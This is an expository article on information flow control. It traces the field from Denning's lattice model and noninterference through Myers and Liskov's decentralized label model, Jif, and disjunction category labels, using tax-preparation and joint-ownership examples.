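# Decentralized labels: owner-controlled information policies among mutually distrusting agents

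## Information flow, mutual distrust and agent boundaries

Information flow control is the branch of computer security concerned with where information goes after a program obtains it. Such a system gives each piece of data a label that specifies which flows of that data are allowed, and tracks the labels as programs copy the data, combine it with other data and compute new results. The decentralized label model applies this approach to people and organisations that have to compute together but do not trust one another. Myers and Liskov proposed it in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), while both were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One label can hold several policies, each with its own owner, and an owner can relax only its own policy.

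The parties in such a system are principals, the entities whose interests a security policy protects and on whose behalf programs may act. A principal can be a person, a group, a role such as "manager", an organisation or an agent. Programs run with the authority of one or more principals, or of none.

### Reading data and passing it on

Most computers protect data by access control. The owner of a file lists who may open it, and the operating system checks the list whenever a program tries to open the file. Suppose Bob prepares his tax return with software from a firm he knows little about. The software can't do the job unless Bob lets it read his income figures. Access control determines whether the software may read the figures, but not what it does with them afterwards. It could send them to a stranger or write them to a file that anyone can open. Myers and Liskov give this example in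 *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), their fuller account of the model.

To give access only to software that will not leak, Bob needs a way to identify that software. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that these programs are exactly the ones that obey a much stronger rule about information flow, and that access control cannot identify them. Encryption does not solve this problem either, since it protects data in transit but gives no assurance about what the recipient does after decrypting it. In a small system, the owner can hand data only to code that he or she trusts completely. Myers and Liskov observe that this becomes unworkable as systems grow, because the owner must also trust every further piece of code that the data might reach.

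### Denning's ordering of labels

The mathematics of the subject goes back to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Denning assigns a security class, which serves as a label, to everything that can hold information, from a file to a single program variable. She then defines a relation between classes, written A → B, which means that information in class A may flow into class B. The smallest useful case has two classes, public and secret, and information may flow from a public file into a secret one but not the other way.

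Denning derives most of this relation's properties from the meaning of flow. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, because a program could move the information through B, and forbidding the direct flow would achieve nothing. If A → B and B → A, the two classes are in effect one, since information in either can move to the other.

When a program adds a secret number to a public one, the result carries information about both. Its label must be strict enough for both sources, and ideally no stricter. The least restrictive label that is strict enough is called the join of the two sources' labels. For example, the join of public and secret is secret. A finite set of labels ordered by strictness is a lattice if every pair has a join and one label is less strict than all the others.

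A lattice can contain classes that are not ranked relative to each other. Denning describes a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, in which a class is any subset of those three categories. A result computed from someone's medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}, and it may flow only into places whose class includes both. Information may not flow between {medical} and {financial} in either direction, because neither class includes the other.

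Tracking flows takes more than watching what programs copy. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who reads b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if a was not zero and the program never changed b. If a is secret and b is public, the statement leaks information about a. Denning calls this an implicit flow. It is one reason later work checks the whole text of a program before running it, because a monitor that observes only a single run cannot see the branch the program did not take.

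### Noninterference and integrity

An ordering of labels tells a system which flows to forbid. It does not yet say what an observer would fail to learn if the system worked. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied that test and named it noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Formally, take any sequence w of commands that users might give the machine, and strike out every command from group G to get a shorter sequence w′. Then G does not interfere with user u if

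out(w, u) = out(w′, u) for every w,

where out(w, u) is what u sees after the machine has carried out w. To user u, the world looks the same as if G had never logged in.

The usual definition of noninterference for programs compares two runs with the same public input but different secret inputs. Noninterference fails if an observer of the public output can ever tell the runs apart. A program may therefore copy a public number over a secret one, but it may not set a public variable to 1 when a secret number is odd and to 0 otherwise, even though this never copies the secret itself. Whether a program satisfies noninterference also depends on what the observer can measure. Sabelfeld and Myers list running time and power consumption among the channels through which a program can leak information even when its output reveals nothing secret.

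All of this concerns confidentiality, which keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations. Its counterpart, integrity, protects data or behaviour from improper influence by keeping out information from the wrong sources. With two levels, confidentiality forbids flows from secret to public, and integrity forbids flows from untrusted to trusted. For example, text that a stranger typed into a public web form should not determine which account a payroll program pays. Kenneth Biba noticed in 1977 that the same methods work for both if the direction of permitted flows is reversed. The symmetry is imperfect because a program can also ruin the integrity of data without any outsider involved, for instance by calculating a sum incorrectly.

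### Why secrets have to come out

Strict noninterference would forbid much ordinary computing. A login program's yes or no depends on the stored password, so the guesser learns a little from every failed guess. Myers and Liskov estimate the expected gain per guess at far less than one bit if passwords are hard to guess, which is small enough to accept. An encrypted message depends on the secret text, and the sender encrypts it in order to send it over a public line. Bob's finished tax form would be useless if nobody could read it.

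Joining two labels produces one at least as strict as either, so the results of long computations tend to end up with stricter labels than anyone wanted, a problem known as label creep. Denning's lattice has a highest class that can receive information from every other class but cannot release it to any of them, and much of a system's output drifts towards that class unless there is some way to relax labels. Systems therefore need declassification, the deliberate weakening of a confidentiality policy so that more principals may read the data. According to Myers and Liskov, every practical system for controlling information flow includes some form of it.

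The first systems followed military practice in deciding who should hold that power. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes how this worked on paper. Documents carry a classification from unclassified up to top secret, officials carry a clearance, and information moves only upwards unless an authorised person deliberately declassifies it. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned this into a model for computers in 1973, in response to US Air Force worries about shared mainframes. Its two main rules are that no process may read data above its own level and no process may write data to a lower level. The second rule guards against malicious code. A program that an officer with a secret clearance runs in good faith might contain a hidden routine that copies secret files to where its author can collect them.

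But a ban on writing information to a lower level also blocks authorised people who have a legitimate reason to do so. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed for trusted subjects, which are exempt from the ban because someone has vouched that they will not abuse the exemption. Anderson's example is a word processor that helps an intelligence analyst scrub a top secret document down to secret. The arrangement was reasonable enough in its original setting, because one institution set the levels, vetted the staff and approved the software, and a program with power over every label was under the same authority as everything else on the machine.

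Landwehr's 1981 survey of formal security models complained that the Bell and LaPadula model could handle downgrading and sanitization only through trusted processes, while giving little guidance on which processes deserved the trust. Designers had to either severely limit what their systems could do or rely heavily on these exemptions. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to allow components with unlimited privileges, and wanted policies that state precisely what such components may do. The complaint seems fair, because the model's proofs don't cover the flows that release secrets, and decisions about those flows are the hardest to make.

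### When there is no common judge

The firm that distributes Bob's tax software, called Preparer by Myers and Liskov, also has information to protect. The software fills in Bob's form using Preparer's proprietary database, which might contain methods for minimising tax. Bob wants the form without exposing his finances, and Preparer wants to sell the form without exposing its database. This is mutual distrust, in which parties must work together but none accepts another, or any common authority, as the judge of its security.

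Two secrecy levels can't keep Bob's figures and Preparer's database separate, because if both are "secret", anyone with clearance for secrets can read both. Denning's subsets can separate them, with Bob's figures labeled {Bob} and the database labeled {Preparer}. Anything the software computes from the two then carries the join, {Bob, Preparer}, which neither party alone may read. That label is right for the half-finished work, but Bob needs to see the finished form, so somebody has to remove Preparer from its label.

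A trusted subject of the old kind could remove Preparer's mark, but it could also remove Bob's. If Preparer ran the trusted subject, it could release Bob's finances, and if Bob ran it, he could release the database. Both would have to trust a neutral third party, which would also have to judge how much of the database a tax form reveals and whether that matters. Preparer is much better placed to judge this, and may well accept the leak provided that it charges more for each form than the information in the form is worth.

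The lattice does not record who owns each mark. Myers and Liskov started from this problem in 1997. They noted that most earlier models assumed a single central policy on how information may flow, which suits a monolithic organisation better than a collection of independent users. One of their examples is a medical study. Patients release their records for statistical use only, and the researchers analyse the records with a package whose owners have their own confidential database. Publishing the results requires relaxing a restriction four times: an agent acting for the patients passes abridged records to the researchers, the researchers open them to the package, the package's owners release the analysis to the researchers, and the researchers publish it. There is probably no one whom all these people would trust with all four decisions.

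Although Bob and Preparer distrust each other, both must trust the machine that runs the software and enforces the labels. If Bob fully controlled that machine, he could read the database.

### Membranes

Research on AI safety has separately developed a similar concern with who controls what crosses a border. The researcher Andrew Critch began a series of essays on "boundaries" in 2022. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of the world. Chipmonk (2023), in an introduction on the web forum LessWrong, collects Critch's examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border. Chipmonk often prefers the word "membrane", because "boundary" can suggest an arbitrary constraint or a social norm. An agent's membrane separates its inside from its surroundings and carries influence between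 them, inwards as perception and outwards as action. Infiltration is the flow of influence or information into the agent across the membrane, and exfiltration is the flow out. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines both as measurable quantities that count only what bypasses the proper channels of perception and action, so a perfect boundary has neither. Critch does not treat every crossing as a violation. Two paramecia (single-celled organisms) may open their membranes to exchange DNA, and if each opens through its own decision process, neither has violated the other.

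The paramecium that opens itself, like Preparer signing off on a tax form, decides what may cross its own border without relying on an outside authority to decide correctly for it. That pattern is attractive for a world of many agents with no common superior. But when Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference, they expressly set aside what people can infer, by logic or statistics, from information they were entitled to see. Several owners might each release something harmless, and an observer might infer something sensitive by combining the releases. This leaves open whether each agent's control over the rules for its own information is enough to protect them all.

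## Each principal owns its own policies: the decentralized label model

In Denning's scheme, the label {Bob, Preparer} records whose information went into a half-finished tax form, but gives neither party any power over it. Myers and Liskov changed this by assigning an owner to every restriction. Only the owner and the principals it trusts to act for it can relax that restriction, and the owner can do so at any time.

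### Owners and readers

A label in this model is a set of policies, each of the form owner: readers. The owner is the principal for whom the system enforces the policy. The readers are the principals that this owner allows to read the data. Semicolons separate one policy from the next, as in

{o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}

Owner o1 allows r1 and r2 to read the data, and owner o2 allows r2 and r3. The system enforces both policies, so a reader needs permission from both owners, and only r2 has it. The owners themselves can't read the data, because neither has the other's permission.

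A principal that owns no policy in a label places no limit on the data, just as if it had listed every principal as a reader. Public data therefore gets the empty label {}. The policy {o1: } lists no readers, and in Myers and Liskov's 2000 paper it bars everyone, including o1, from reading the data. Myers's 1999 doctoral thesis, *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, instead treats every owner as a reader of its own policy, which shortens many labels and makes little other difference.

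A reader can see data without controlling it. In Myers and Liskov's example of a bank, a customer's account carries the label {C: B, C}, where C is the customer and B the bank. The bank can read the balance, but only the customer can let anyone else read it. The bank's record of its total assets carries {B: B}. Every deposit changes that total, which moves information about the customer into a record the customer does not control, and the bank cannot authorize this alone. A short program called the totaller, which acts for both the customer and the bank, therefore updates the total. Myers and Liskov suggest that it could be a certified industry-standard component, or part of an audit service outside the bank's control. The customer still has to trust some software at the bank, but much less of it than before.

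In this model, information leaks only when it leaves the system, for example through a screen, a printer or a network connection. A program may compute with data that none of the principals it runs for can read, because it can only store the result or send it somewhere with a label at least as strict. Bob can therefore give his income figures to software he does not trust.

### Acting for another principal

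One principal can act for another, which gives it all of the other's powers. The notation p ≽ q means that p acts for q. Every principal acts for itself, and if p acts for q and q acts for r, then p acts for r.

The model represents groups and roles as principals, so they need no separate mechanism. A group is a principal for which each member acts. If Amy acts for the principal *nurses*, she can read whatever the nurses may read, and she can release data that the nurses own without asking the other members. Similarly, Carl might act for the role *manager* in one job and *doctor* in another. If he uses one role at a time, he is less likely to leak data from the first job into the second.

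Anyone with the authority of q can add the relation p ≽ q. This doesn't require p's permission, because it only adds to p's powers, so the system needs no central administrator. But the grant must cover all of q's powers. A user who only wants a colleague to read her files must also give the colleague the power to release them, which is dangerous if the colleague is careless or hostile. Myers and Liskov consider finer grants desirable, such as separate reads-for and declassifies-for relations, and note that a more complex hierarchy of principals can represent them.

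The relation also lets each user set up private levels of secrecy. In Myers's example, a user creates three principals called *secret*, *classified* and *unclassified*, where *secret* acts for *classified* and *classified* acts for *unclassified*. The user then lets each acquaintance act for one of them. If a file lists *classified* as its reader, people at the *classified* and *secret* levels can read it. Every user can have a military-style hierarchy like this, and users don't have to agree on who belongs at which level.

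### When a new label is safe

When a program stores a value in a variable, the value takes on the variable's label. This is a relabeling, and any program may do it, whatever its authority, provided that the new label is at least as strict as the old one. Myers and Liskov list four kinds of change that always meet this condition:

- Removing a reader from a policy.
- Adding a policy, because all the earlier ones remain in force.
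- Adding a reader that acts for a reader already on the list. The newcomer could already read the data by using the other's powers.
- Replacing the owner of a policy with a principal that acts for that owner. No one gains the power to relax the policy by this.

The model's first relabeling rule only allowed removing readers and adding policies. Myers uses a hospital example to show that this is too strict. A patient's record carries the policy (patient: doctors), where *doctors* is a group. Doctor B wants to read the record on a screen labeled {records: doctor B}, which means the health organisation's records office has certified that only doctor B sees the screen. Doctor B acts for the group, and the records office acts for the patient, who has to trust it with the record anyway. Showing the record on this screen is harmless, but the first rule blocks it because the two policies have different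 owners and readers. A program with the patient's authority would have to declassify the record, which is more power than the task needs. With all four changes available, any program can add doctor B as a reader, remove the group, and replace the patient with the records office as owner.

To check a program, a compiler has to know whether some sequence of these changes leads from one label to another. It does not have to search for the sequence, because a single rule gives the answer. Let R(I) be the effective readers of a policy I, which are the principals on its list together with everyone who acts for one of them. A policy J covers a policy I, written I ⊑ J, if

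owner(J) ≽ owner(I) and R(J) ⊆ R(I).

Policy J covers policy I if J's owner is I's owner or acts for it, and J permits no reader that I excludes. A label L1 may change to L2, written L1 ⊑ L2, if every policy in L1 is covered by some policy in L2. In the hospital example, (records: doctor B) meets both conditions for covering (patient: doctors).

Myers and Liskov call this the complete relabeling rule. They formalized it in *Complete, Safe Information Flow with Decentralized Labels* (1998), and Myers's thesis contains the proofs. In the thesis, a label is a set of permitted flows, each a pair (o, r) meaning that, as far as o is concerned, r may read the data. A relabeling is safe if the new label permits no flow that the old one forbade.

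The difficulty is that flows depend on who acts for whom, and a compiler knows only part of that. Between the check and the run, someone may join a group or take on a role. Let X(L, P) be the flows that label L permits when P is the set of acts-for relations. If P is what the compiler knows, safety requires

X(L2, P′) ⊆ X(L1, P′) for every P′ that contains P.

The rule is sound, because every relabeling it allows passes this test, and complete, because every relabeling it forbids fails. For any forbidden relabeling, Myers shows how to construct a new principal whose powers would let it read data that the old label protected. A compiler with the same information therefore can't use a more permissive rule without risking a leak.

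Completeness explains why the rule requires a single new policy to cover the original one, rather than letting several cover it together. Suppose a program tries to change {Amy: Carl} to {Amy: Carl, Dora; Amy: Carl, Ed}. Only Carl is on both new lists, so the new label looks as strict as the old one. But if Fay later acts for both Dora and Ed, she satisfies both new policies and can read the data, which she could not have done under the old label. The rule forbids the change because neither new policy covers the original one.

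The proofs cover acts-for relations that are added after the check, but not relations that are removed. Myers and Liskov assume that principals rarely revoke these relations. That seems reasonable for a hospital's list of doctors, but less so where parties make and end arrangements quickly.

### Combining data

The join of two labels, which goes on anything that a program computes from both sources, is the union of their policies:

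L1 ⊔ L2 = L1 ∪ L2

When one policy in the union covers another, the system can drop the weaker one. For example, the join of {Amy: Ben} and {Amy: Ben, Carl} reduces to {Amy: Ben}.

When two labels each had a policy from the same owner, the 1997 version of the model joined them by keeping one policy for that owner, which listed only the readers common to both. Suppose that Amy allows the nurses to read one item and the researchers to read another. The two lists share no member, so under the 1997 rule nobody could read a result that draws on both items. The later join gives {Amy: nurses; Amy: researchers}, which lets a person who acts for both groups read the result. The stricter rule gave Amy no extra protection against that person, whom she already allowed to read each item.

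### Releasing data

Declassification is the only operation that makes a label weaker, and it depends on the authority of the running program. Suppose that the program runs with the authority of a set of principals A. Let LA be the label that contains the policy {p: }, with no readers, for every p in A. The program may then change label L1 to label L2 if

L1 ⊑ L2 ⊔ LA.

This is the ordinary relabeling rule with {p: } added to the right-hand side. An empty reader list is a subset of every reader list, so {p: } covers any policy owned by p or by a principal that p acts for. The program can weaken or remove those policies. L2 must cover all other policies, so the program cannot weaken them.

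Now the tax example can run to its end. Bob gives his figures the label {Bob: Bob}, and Preparer's database carries {Preparer: Preparer}. Bob's spreadsheet runs with Bob's authority. The tax program, which Myers and Liskov call WebTax, runs with Preparer's. As soon as WebTax combines the two sources, its intermediate results carry the join:

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}

Nobody is on both lists, so neither party can read these results. The label is useful to Preparer as well as to Bob, since a bug in WebTax might otherwise print part of the database.

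The finished form starts out with the same label. To hand it over, WebTax has to change the label to {Bob: Bob}. WebTax has Preparer's authority, so LA is {Preparer: }, and the rule requires

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} ⊑ {Bob: Bob; Preparer: }.

On the right, (Bob: Bob) covers Bob's policy because the two are identical. The policy (Preparer: ) covers Preparer's policy because the owner is the same and the reader list is empty. The release is allowed, and Bob can read his form.

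Suppose instead that a hidden routine in WebTax tries to remove Bob's policy so that Preparer can read the form. The new label would be {Preparer: Preparer}, and the rule would require

{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer} ⊑ {Preparer: Preparer; Preparer: }.

Some policy on the right has to cover (Bob: Bob), and the owner of that policy has to act for Bob. Preparer owns both policies on the right and does not act for Bob, so the attempt fails. WebTax also cannot add Preparer to the readers of Bob's policy, because {Bob, Preparer} is not a subset of {Bob}. It cannot send Bob's figures over an open network connection either, because the connection has the label {}. Anything WebTax computes from the figures inherits Bob's policy through the join, so the same restrictions apply.

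Preparer can limit the damage from bugs in WebTax by giving its authority only to a short routine that performs the final release, while the rest of the program runs with no authority. Myers adds that other programs must not be able to call this routine freely, or Bob could use it to extract data that Preparer never meant to release. The label rules cannot catch that mistake, because they establish only that the release has Preparer's authority. Preparer must judge how much of the database the form reveals.

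Because the policies in a join stay separate, WebTax can compute with the database under full protection and remove Preparer's policy only from the final answer. If Preparer had to release the database before WebTax combined it with Bob's figures, the database would lose its protection against bugs for the whole computation.

The same example shows why each owner needs its own list of readers. A simpler label would have one list of owners and one list of the readers they all allow. For the tax form, it would list Bob and Preparer as owners and no readers. If Preparer then gave up its claim, Bob would be the only owner, but the reader list would stay empty because the label would not record that Bob allows himself to read the form. Similarly, if o2 withdraws its policy from the label {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}, the remaining label {o1: r1, r2} lets r1 read the data. A shared list would have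 contained only r2, with no record that o1 also allowed r1.

Other researchers had already attached owners to restrictions. Myers and Liskov acknowledge a similar idea in ORAC, a 1990 model by McCollum and colleagues that approximated the "originator-controlled release" markings of US defence and intelligence agencies. ORAC had no declassification, so its labels could only become stricter as programs ran. Combining ownership with the power to declassify is the larger advance, because it removes the need for a program with power over every label. Each principal can loosen only its own policies, which the ordering of labels forbids others to do.

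### Where the labels end

Labels protect data only inside the system that enforces them, so the label on an output channel must accurately list who can read the output. If ten people can read a printer's output but its label lists only two, data meant for those two can leak to the other eight. In 1997 Myers and Liskov left the creation of output channels to trusted code with information about the physical devices, which kept a small central authority in a model meant to do without one.

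The later version removes it. A program can create only a raw channel, which has the label {} and can therefore carry only public data. To build a channel with a label L from it, someone writes a procedure that accepts data labeled L, declassifies it to {} and sends it out. The declassification requires the authority of every owner in L, so in effect the owners decide whether they believe that the channel reaches only the listed readers. Myers mentions two grounds for believing it, a secure physical connection and encryption that only the intended recipients can undo.

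When two computers enforce labels separately, and the labels at the two ends of a connection do not match, data could come back from a round trip with a weaker label than it left with. Bhardwaj and Prasad (2020), in *Secure Information Flow Connections*, work out how two organisations can prevent this while each keeps its own principals. The organisations, for example a university and an affiliated college, agree on a translation in each direction that gives every principal a counterpart on the other side. The translations must preserve who acts for whom. A principal translated there and back must come out as itself or as one that acts for it, and further round trips must not change the result.

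Translating a label then means replacing each owner and reader with its counterpart. Bhardwaj and Prasad prove that a label translated to the other side and back is at least as strict as the original, so the college's data gains no new readers at the college by passing through the university. Declassification also remains safe across the connection, as long as the programs on the two sides run with matching authority and neither hierarchy changes. The result suits organisations that can negotiate a stable agreement, and neither has to adopt the other's rules internally.

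### Integrity

Integrity policies have the same form as confidentiality policies, with writers in place of readers. The policy {o: w1, w2} is a guarantee by o that only w1 and w2 have affected the value. A label can hold guarantees from several owners, and each principal can decide whose guarantees to rely on.

Adding a policy to a confidentiality label makes it stricter, but adding a guarantee to an integrity label lets the data be used in more places, so the ordering is reversed for integrity. The empty integrity label {} gives no guarantee, so it is the most restrictive, and data with this label may go only where nobody requires a guarantee. For any two labels, L1 ⊑ L2 holds for confidentiality exactly when L2 ⊑ L1 holds for integrity labels of the same form.

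A variable with the integrity label {o: w1, w2} can store a value labeled {o: w1}, since the value has had fewer influences than the variable allows. It cannot store a value labeled {o: w1, w3} unless w3 acts for w2. It can store a value labeled {o: w1; o′: w3}, because o guarantees that only w1 has affected the value, and the guarantee from o′ is not needed. If a program adds a value labeled {o: w1} to one labeled {o: w2}, the sum is labeled {o: w1, w2}. If either value had no guarantee from o, the sum would have none from o.

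The counterpart of declassification is adding a guarantee or removing writers from an existing one. A principal might do this after checking data from an unreliable source. The program needs the authority of the guarantee's owner, and other principals are unaffected unless they trust that owner to act for them.

Integrity also requires labels on code, because a faulty routine can spoil a result regardless of how its inputs are labeled. Each function has an integrity label, which the system joins to the label of each value the function computes. The function's label should usually list the code's author as a writer, though a different principal may vouch for the code.

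### Checking programs before they run

Myers and Liskov built the model into Jif (Java Information Flow), an extension of the Java programming language. A programmer can write a label next to a variable's type. For example, the declaration int{p: p} describes an integer that p owns and that only p, or someone who acts for p, can read. Before a program runs, Jif's compiler checks every assignment against the relabeling rule and rejects any program that could break it. The compiler can infer most labels on local variables, and a procedure can accept arguments without fixing their labels in advance.

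Implicit flows like the one in Denning's example are one reason to check a program before it runs. Another is that a failed check at run time may itself reveal a secret. Suppose a program sets a public variable x to 1 only if a secret b is true. If a monitor stops the program at that point, anyone who sees it stop learns that b was true. If a compiler rejects the program instead, the rejection reveals nothing about b.

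Jif handles such branches with a program-counter label, which represents what someone could learn from knowing that the program has reached a given statement. In this example, the label starts as {}. Inside the branch it becomes the label of b, because the program gets there only if b is true. Every value the program computes there, including the constant 1, must have a label at least that strict. Storing the 1 in x therefore requires {b} ⊑ {x}, where {b} and {x} are the labels of the two variables. This requirement is not met, so the compiler rejects the assignment.

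After the branch, the two paths meet again. Reaching that point reveals nothing about b, so the program-counter label returns to its value before the branch. Myers and Liskov reason the same way about loops, but there the argument assumes that programs finish, or at least that nobody can learn anything from one that does not. A loop that runs forever when a secret is true would break this assumption if someone could notice that the program had not finished.

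A password checker shows how these rules work together. The stored passwords belong to a principal called *root*, whose policy lists no readers. The checker compares a guess with the stored passwords inside a branch, so its yes-or-no answer picks up root's policy and cannot be returned to the user until the program explicitly declassifies it. The compiler permits this only because the code declares that it runs with root's authority, and installing code with such a declaration requires root's permission. Myers and Liskov count only three annotations beyond what the same program would need in ordinary Java.

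Some labels, such as those on files in a file system, are unknown until a program runs. Jif therefore allows labels and principals to be values that a program can test, and the compiler checks that the results of these tests do not leak information. A program can also test whether one principal acts for another, and the compiler relies on that relation only in the code that runs when the test succeeds.

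The best argument for the model is that a principal that gives its authority to no running program does not need to inspect anyone's code, or even know which other parties exist. Noninterference should hold with respect to that principal, so its secrets have no effect on anything unauthorised readers see. If it does give its authority to a program, only the explicit declassifications made with that authority need careful review. Two modules that have each passed the check can also run together without a fresh analysis, as long as each uses the other according to its declared labels.

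In 2000, no one had yet proved that the whole Jif language enforces noninterference. The features that made Jif practical, such as objects and inheritance, had prevented a proof, though Myers and Liskov expected one to be feasible soon. Jif also prohibited threads because the timing of parallel threads can leak information, and this ruled out a good deal of ordinary software. The guarantee also assumes that the machine enforcing the labels can be trusted.

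### Policies other than reader lists

An owner might want restrictions other than a list of permitted readers. Chen and Chong (2004), in *Owned Policies for Information Security*, generalise the idea to any policy by which an owner restricts the use of their information. They apply their framework to information flow, access control and software licensing.

Such a generalisation seems possible because the relabeling rule uses reader lists only to decide which of two policies is stricter, and other restrictions can be compared in the same way. For example, a licence to run a program on five machines is stricter than a licence for ten. A software firm could own the licence policy on a file while a customer owns its confidentiality policy, and neither would need the power to relax the other's terms.

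Chen and Chong still require that a compiler be able to reason with partial knowledge, since the relations between policies may change before or while a program runs. They also show that computers can infer policies efficiently in some cases. Any practical version of the scheme would need such inference, because few programmers would write an owner and a restriction for every variable by hand.

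## Ownership can be held jointly: labels as logical formulas

In the decentralized label model, every policy has exactly one owner, so two people with equal rights over the same data, such as a couple who file a joint tax return, cannot directly express their joint ownership in a label. *Disjunction Category Labels* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) proposed a notation that lets several principals own one restriction together. Each label is a pair of logical formulas that connect the names of principals with "and" (∧) and "or" (∨).

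### Secrecy and integrity formulas

A disjunction category label, or DC label, is a pair ⟨S, I⟩. The secrecy formula S specifies whose consent is needed to observe the data. The integrity formula I specifies who created the data and may modify it. Bob's income figures are labeled ⟨Bob, Bob⟩ because only he may observe them and he vouches for them. An open network connection is labeled ⟨True, True⟩. As a secrecy formula, True requires nobody's consent, so anyone may observe data sent over the connection. As an integrity formula, it means that nobody vouches for the data received.

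The formulas contain no negation and are in conjunctive normal form. This means that each formula is a series of clauses joined by "and", with only "or" inside a clause. For example, Alice ∨ (Bob ∧ Carla) becomes

[Alice ∨ Bob] ∧ [Alice ∨ Carla].

Equivalent formulas then look the same, which makes labels easy to compare. Stefan and colleagues call each clause a category. The principals in a category own it jointly, and the system trusts each of them to uphold or bypass its restriction.

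Logical implication, written ⟹, decides which flows are safe. Data may move from one label to another, ⟨S1, I1⟩ ⊑ ⟨S2, I2⟩, if

S2 ⟹ S1 and I1 ⟹ I2.

The first condition means that anyone who can meet the new secrecy requirement could already meet the old one, so the move adds no observers. The second means that data can lose integrity guarantees when it moves but cannot gain any. Stefan and colleagues give some examples in the slides for their talk. Data with the secrecy formula Alice ∨ Bob may flow to a place marked Alice ∧ Dan, because anyone with the consent of both Alice and Dan has Alice's consent. It may not flow to Alice ∨ Bob ∨ Charlie, because Charlie could then observe it without consent from Alice or Bob. Data marked Alice ∧ Bob may not flow to Alice, because the new formula no longer requires Bob's consent.

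Without negation, the implication is easy to check. S2 implies S1 exactly when every clause of S1 contains all the principals of some clause of S2. The older model's complete relabeling rule has the same structure, since it requires that each old policy be covered by some new policy.

When a program combines data from two sources, the result carries the join of their labels:

⟨S1, I1⟩ ⊔ ⟨S2, I2⟩ = ⟨S1 ∧ S2, I1 ∨ I2⟩

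In the tax example, WebTax's intermediate results therefore carry ⟨Bob ∧ Preparer, Bob ∨ Preparer⟩. Observing them requires both parties' consent. The integrity formula is weaker than either party's own, because the results could have come from Bob's data or Preparer's. *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores* (2017), which uses the same labels for stored data, explains that in such a case one of the two vouches for the data, but neither takes sole responsibility.

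The counterpart of the join is the meet, ⟨S1 ∨ S2, I1 ∧ I2⟩, the strictest label that can flow to both original labels. A program needs the meet to label an object that it will write to two places. Stefan and colleagues point out that the meet in the 1998 formalization of the decentralized label model is not always the strictest such label. Their meet is always the strictest because it follows from the rules of logic. Their basic library took fewer than 180 lines of Haskell.

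### Releasing data in separate steps

To declassify data, a program exercises privileges, which are usually a conjunction P of the principals it acts for. With these privileges, data may move from ⟨S1, I1⟩ to ⟨S2, I2⟩ if

P ∧ S2 ⟹ S1 and P ∧ I1 ⟹ I2.

The rule lets WebTax, which holds the privilege Preparer, change the secrecy formula of the finished form from Bob ∧ Preparer to Bob, because Preparer ∧ Bob implies Bob ∧ Preparer. WebTax cannot publish the form, because Preparer alone does not imply Bob ∧ Preparer.

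Preparer can therefore consent first and leave the rest to Bob, who may publish the form a year later or never. Stefan and colleagues show that splitting a release into steps never reduces the total consent required. Suppose that a program with privileges P1 changes the secrecy formula from S to S′, and a program with privileges P2 then publishes the data. The first step requires P1 ∧ S′ ⟹ S, and the second requires P2 ⟹ S′. Together these give

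P1 ∧ P2 ⟹ S,

so the two programs between them held all the authority that the original label demanded.

In the older model, owners can also release data one at a time, each by removing its own policy. The result for formulas covers more complicated arrangements. For example, three business partners might want any two of them to be able to release a document. Its secrecy formula is then

[A ∨ B] ∧ [A ∨ C] ∧ [B ∨ C].

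A's consent removes the first two clauses and leaves [B ∨ C]. Either B or C can now read the document and publish it, but A cannot publish it without one of them.

The logic guarantees only that the necessary principals used their privileges, not that they used them wisely. Waye, Buiras and colleagues (2015) warn in *It's My Privilege* that misusing privileges can compromise the security of a system with DC labels.

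### The joint tax return

Suppose Bob wants to file jointly with Alice. He labels the tax data ⟨[Bob ∨ Alice], Bob⟩. When WebTax combines the data with Preparer's database, the secrecy formula becomes [Bob ∨ Alice] ∧ Preparer. Preparer can then observe the results together with either spouse. After WebTax uses its privilege to remove Preparer, the finished return carries [Bob ∨ Alice], and either spouse can read it.

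Stefan and colleagues say that the decentralized label model can express this only by external means, such as adding a principal called AliceBob and listing its relationship to the couple in a central record of who acts for whom. They are right that the couple needs an extra principal in the model as Myers and Liskov published it in 2000. Neither spouse can remove a policy that the other owns, so each can release the return alone only if both of them act for the owner of every policy.

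The older notation works with that extra principal. Alice and Bob each act for AliceBob, and the return is labeled {AliceBob: AliceBob}. Either spouse can then read the return or release it.

The same method can express any secrecy formula. Each clause becomes a policy whose owner and only reader is a group made up of the principals in that clause. The partners' document would need three groups of two. From the formulas alone, a system can derive that data marked [A ∨ B ∨ C] may safely flow to [A ∨ B]. But if the groups are just names, it can derive this only after someone has recorded that the smaller group acts for the larger one.

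The complaint about a central record seems less convincing, because the older model has no central administrator and the couple can set up AliceBob themselves. However, every machine that handles the return needs information about who acts for AliceBob, whereas the formula [Bob ∨ Alice] includes both names in the label. Putting the names there saves some bookkeeping, particularly where data travels between organisations.

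### Three regimes of joint control

A couple might also want a stricter arrangement, in which both can read the return but neither can show it to anyone else without the other's consent. In a third arrangement, neither can read the data until the other releases it. The two notations express these regimes as follows, for parties A and B:

| Regime | Secrecy formula | Decentralized label model |
|---|---|---|
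| Either reads, and either releases | A ∨ B | {G: G}, where A and B each act for the group G |
| Both read, but both must consent to release | A ∧ B, plus clearance for both | {A: A, B; B: A, B} |
| Neither reads until the other releases | A ∧ B | {A: A; B: B} |

The older model handles the second regime easily because it separates the power to read from the power to release. Each party's policy lists both parties as readers, so both can read the data. If A gives up its policy, B's policy still bars everyone else from reading it.

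A DC label uses a single formula, the secrecy formula, to control both who can read data and who can publish it. The Hackage documentation for the authors' software describes this formula as the minimum authority required to make the data completely public. A principal that can satisfy it alone can therefore both read and publish the data. The formula A ∨ B gives each party both powers, while A ∧ B gives neither party either power on its own. No formula over A and B lets a party read the data but not publish it.

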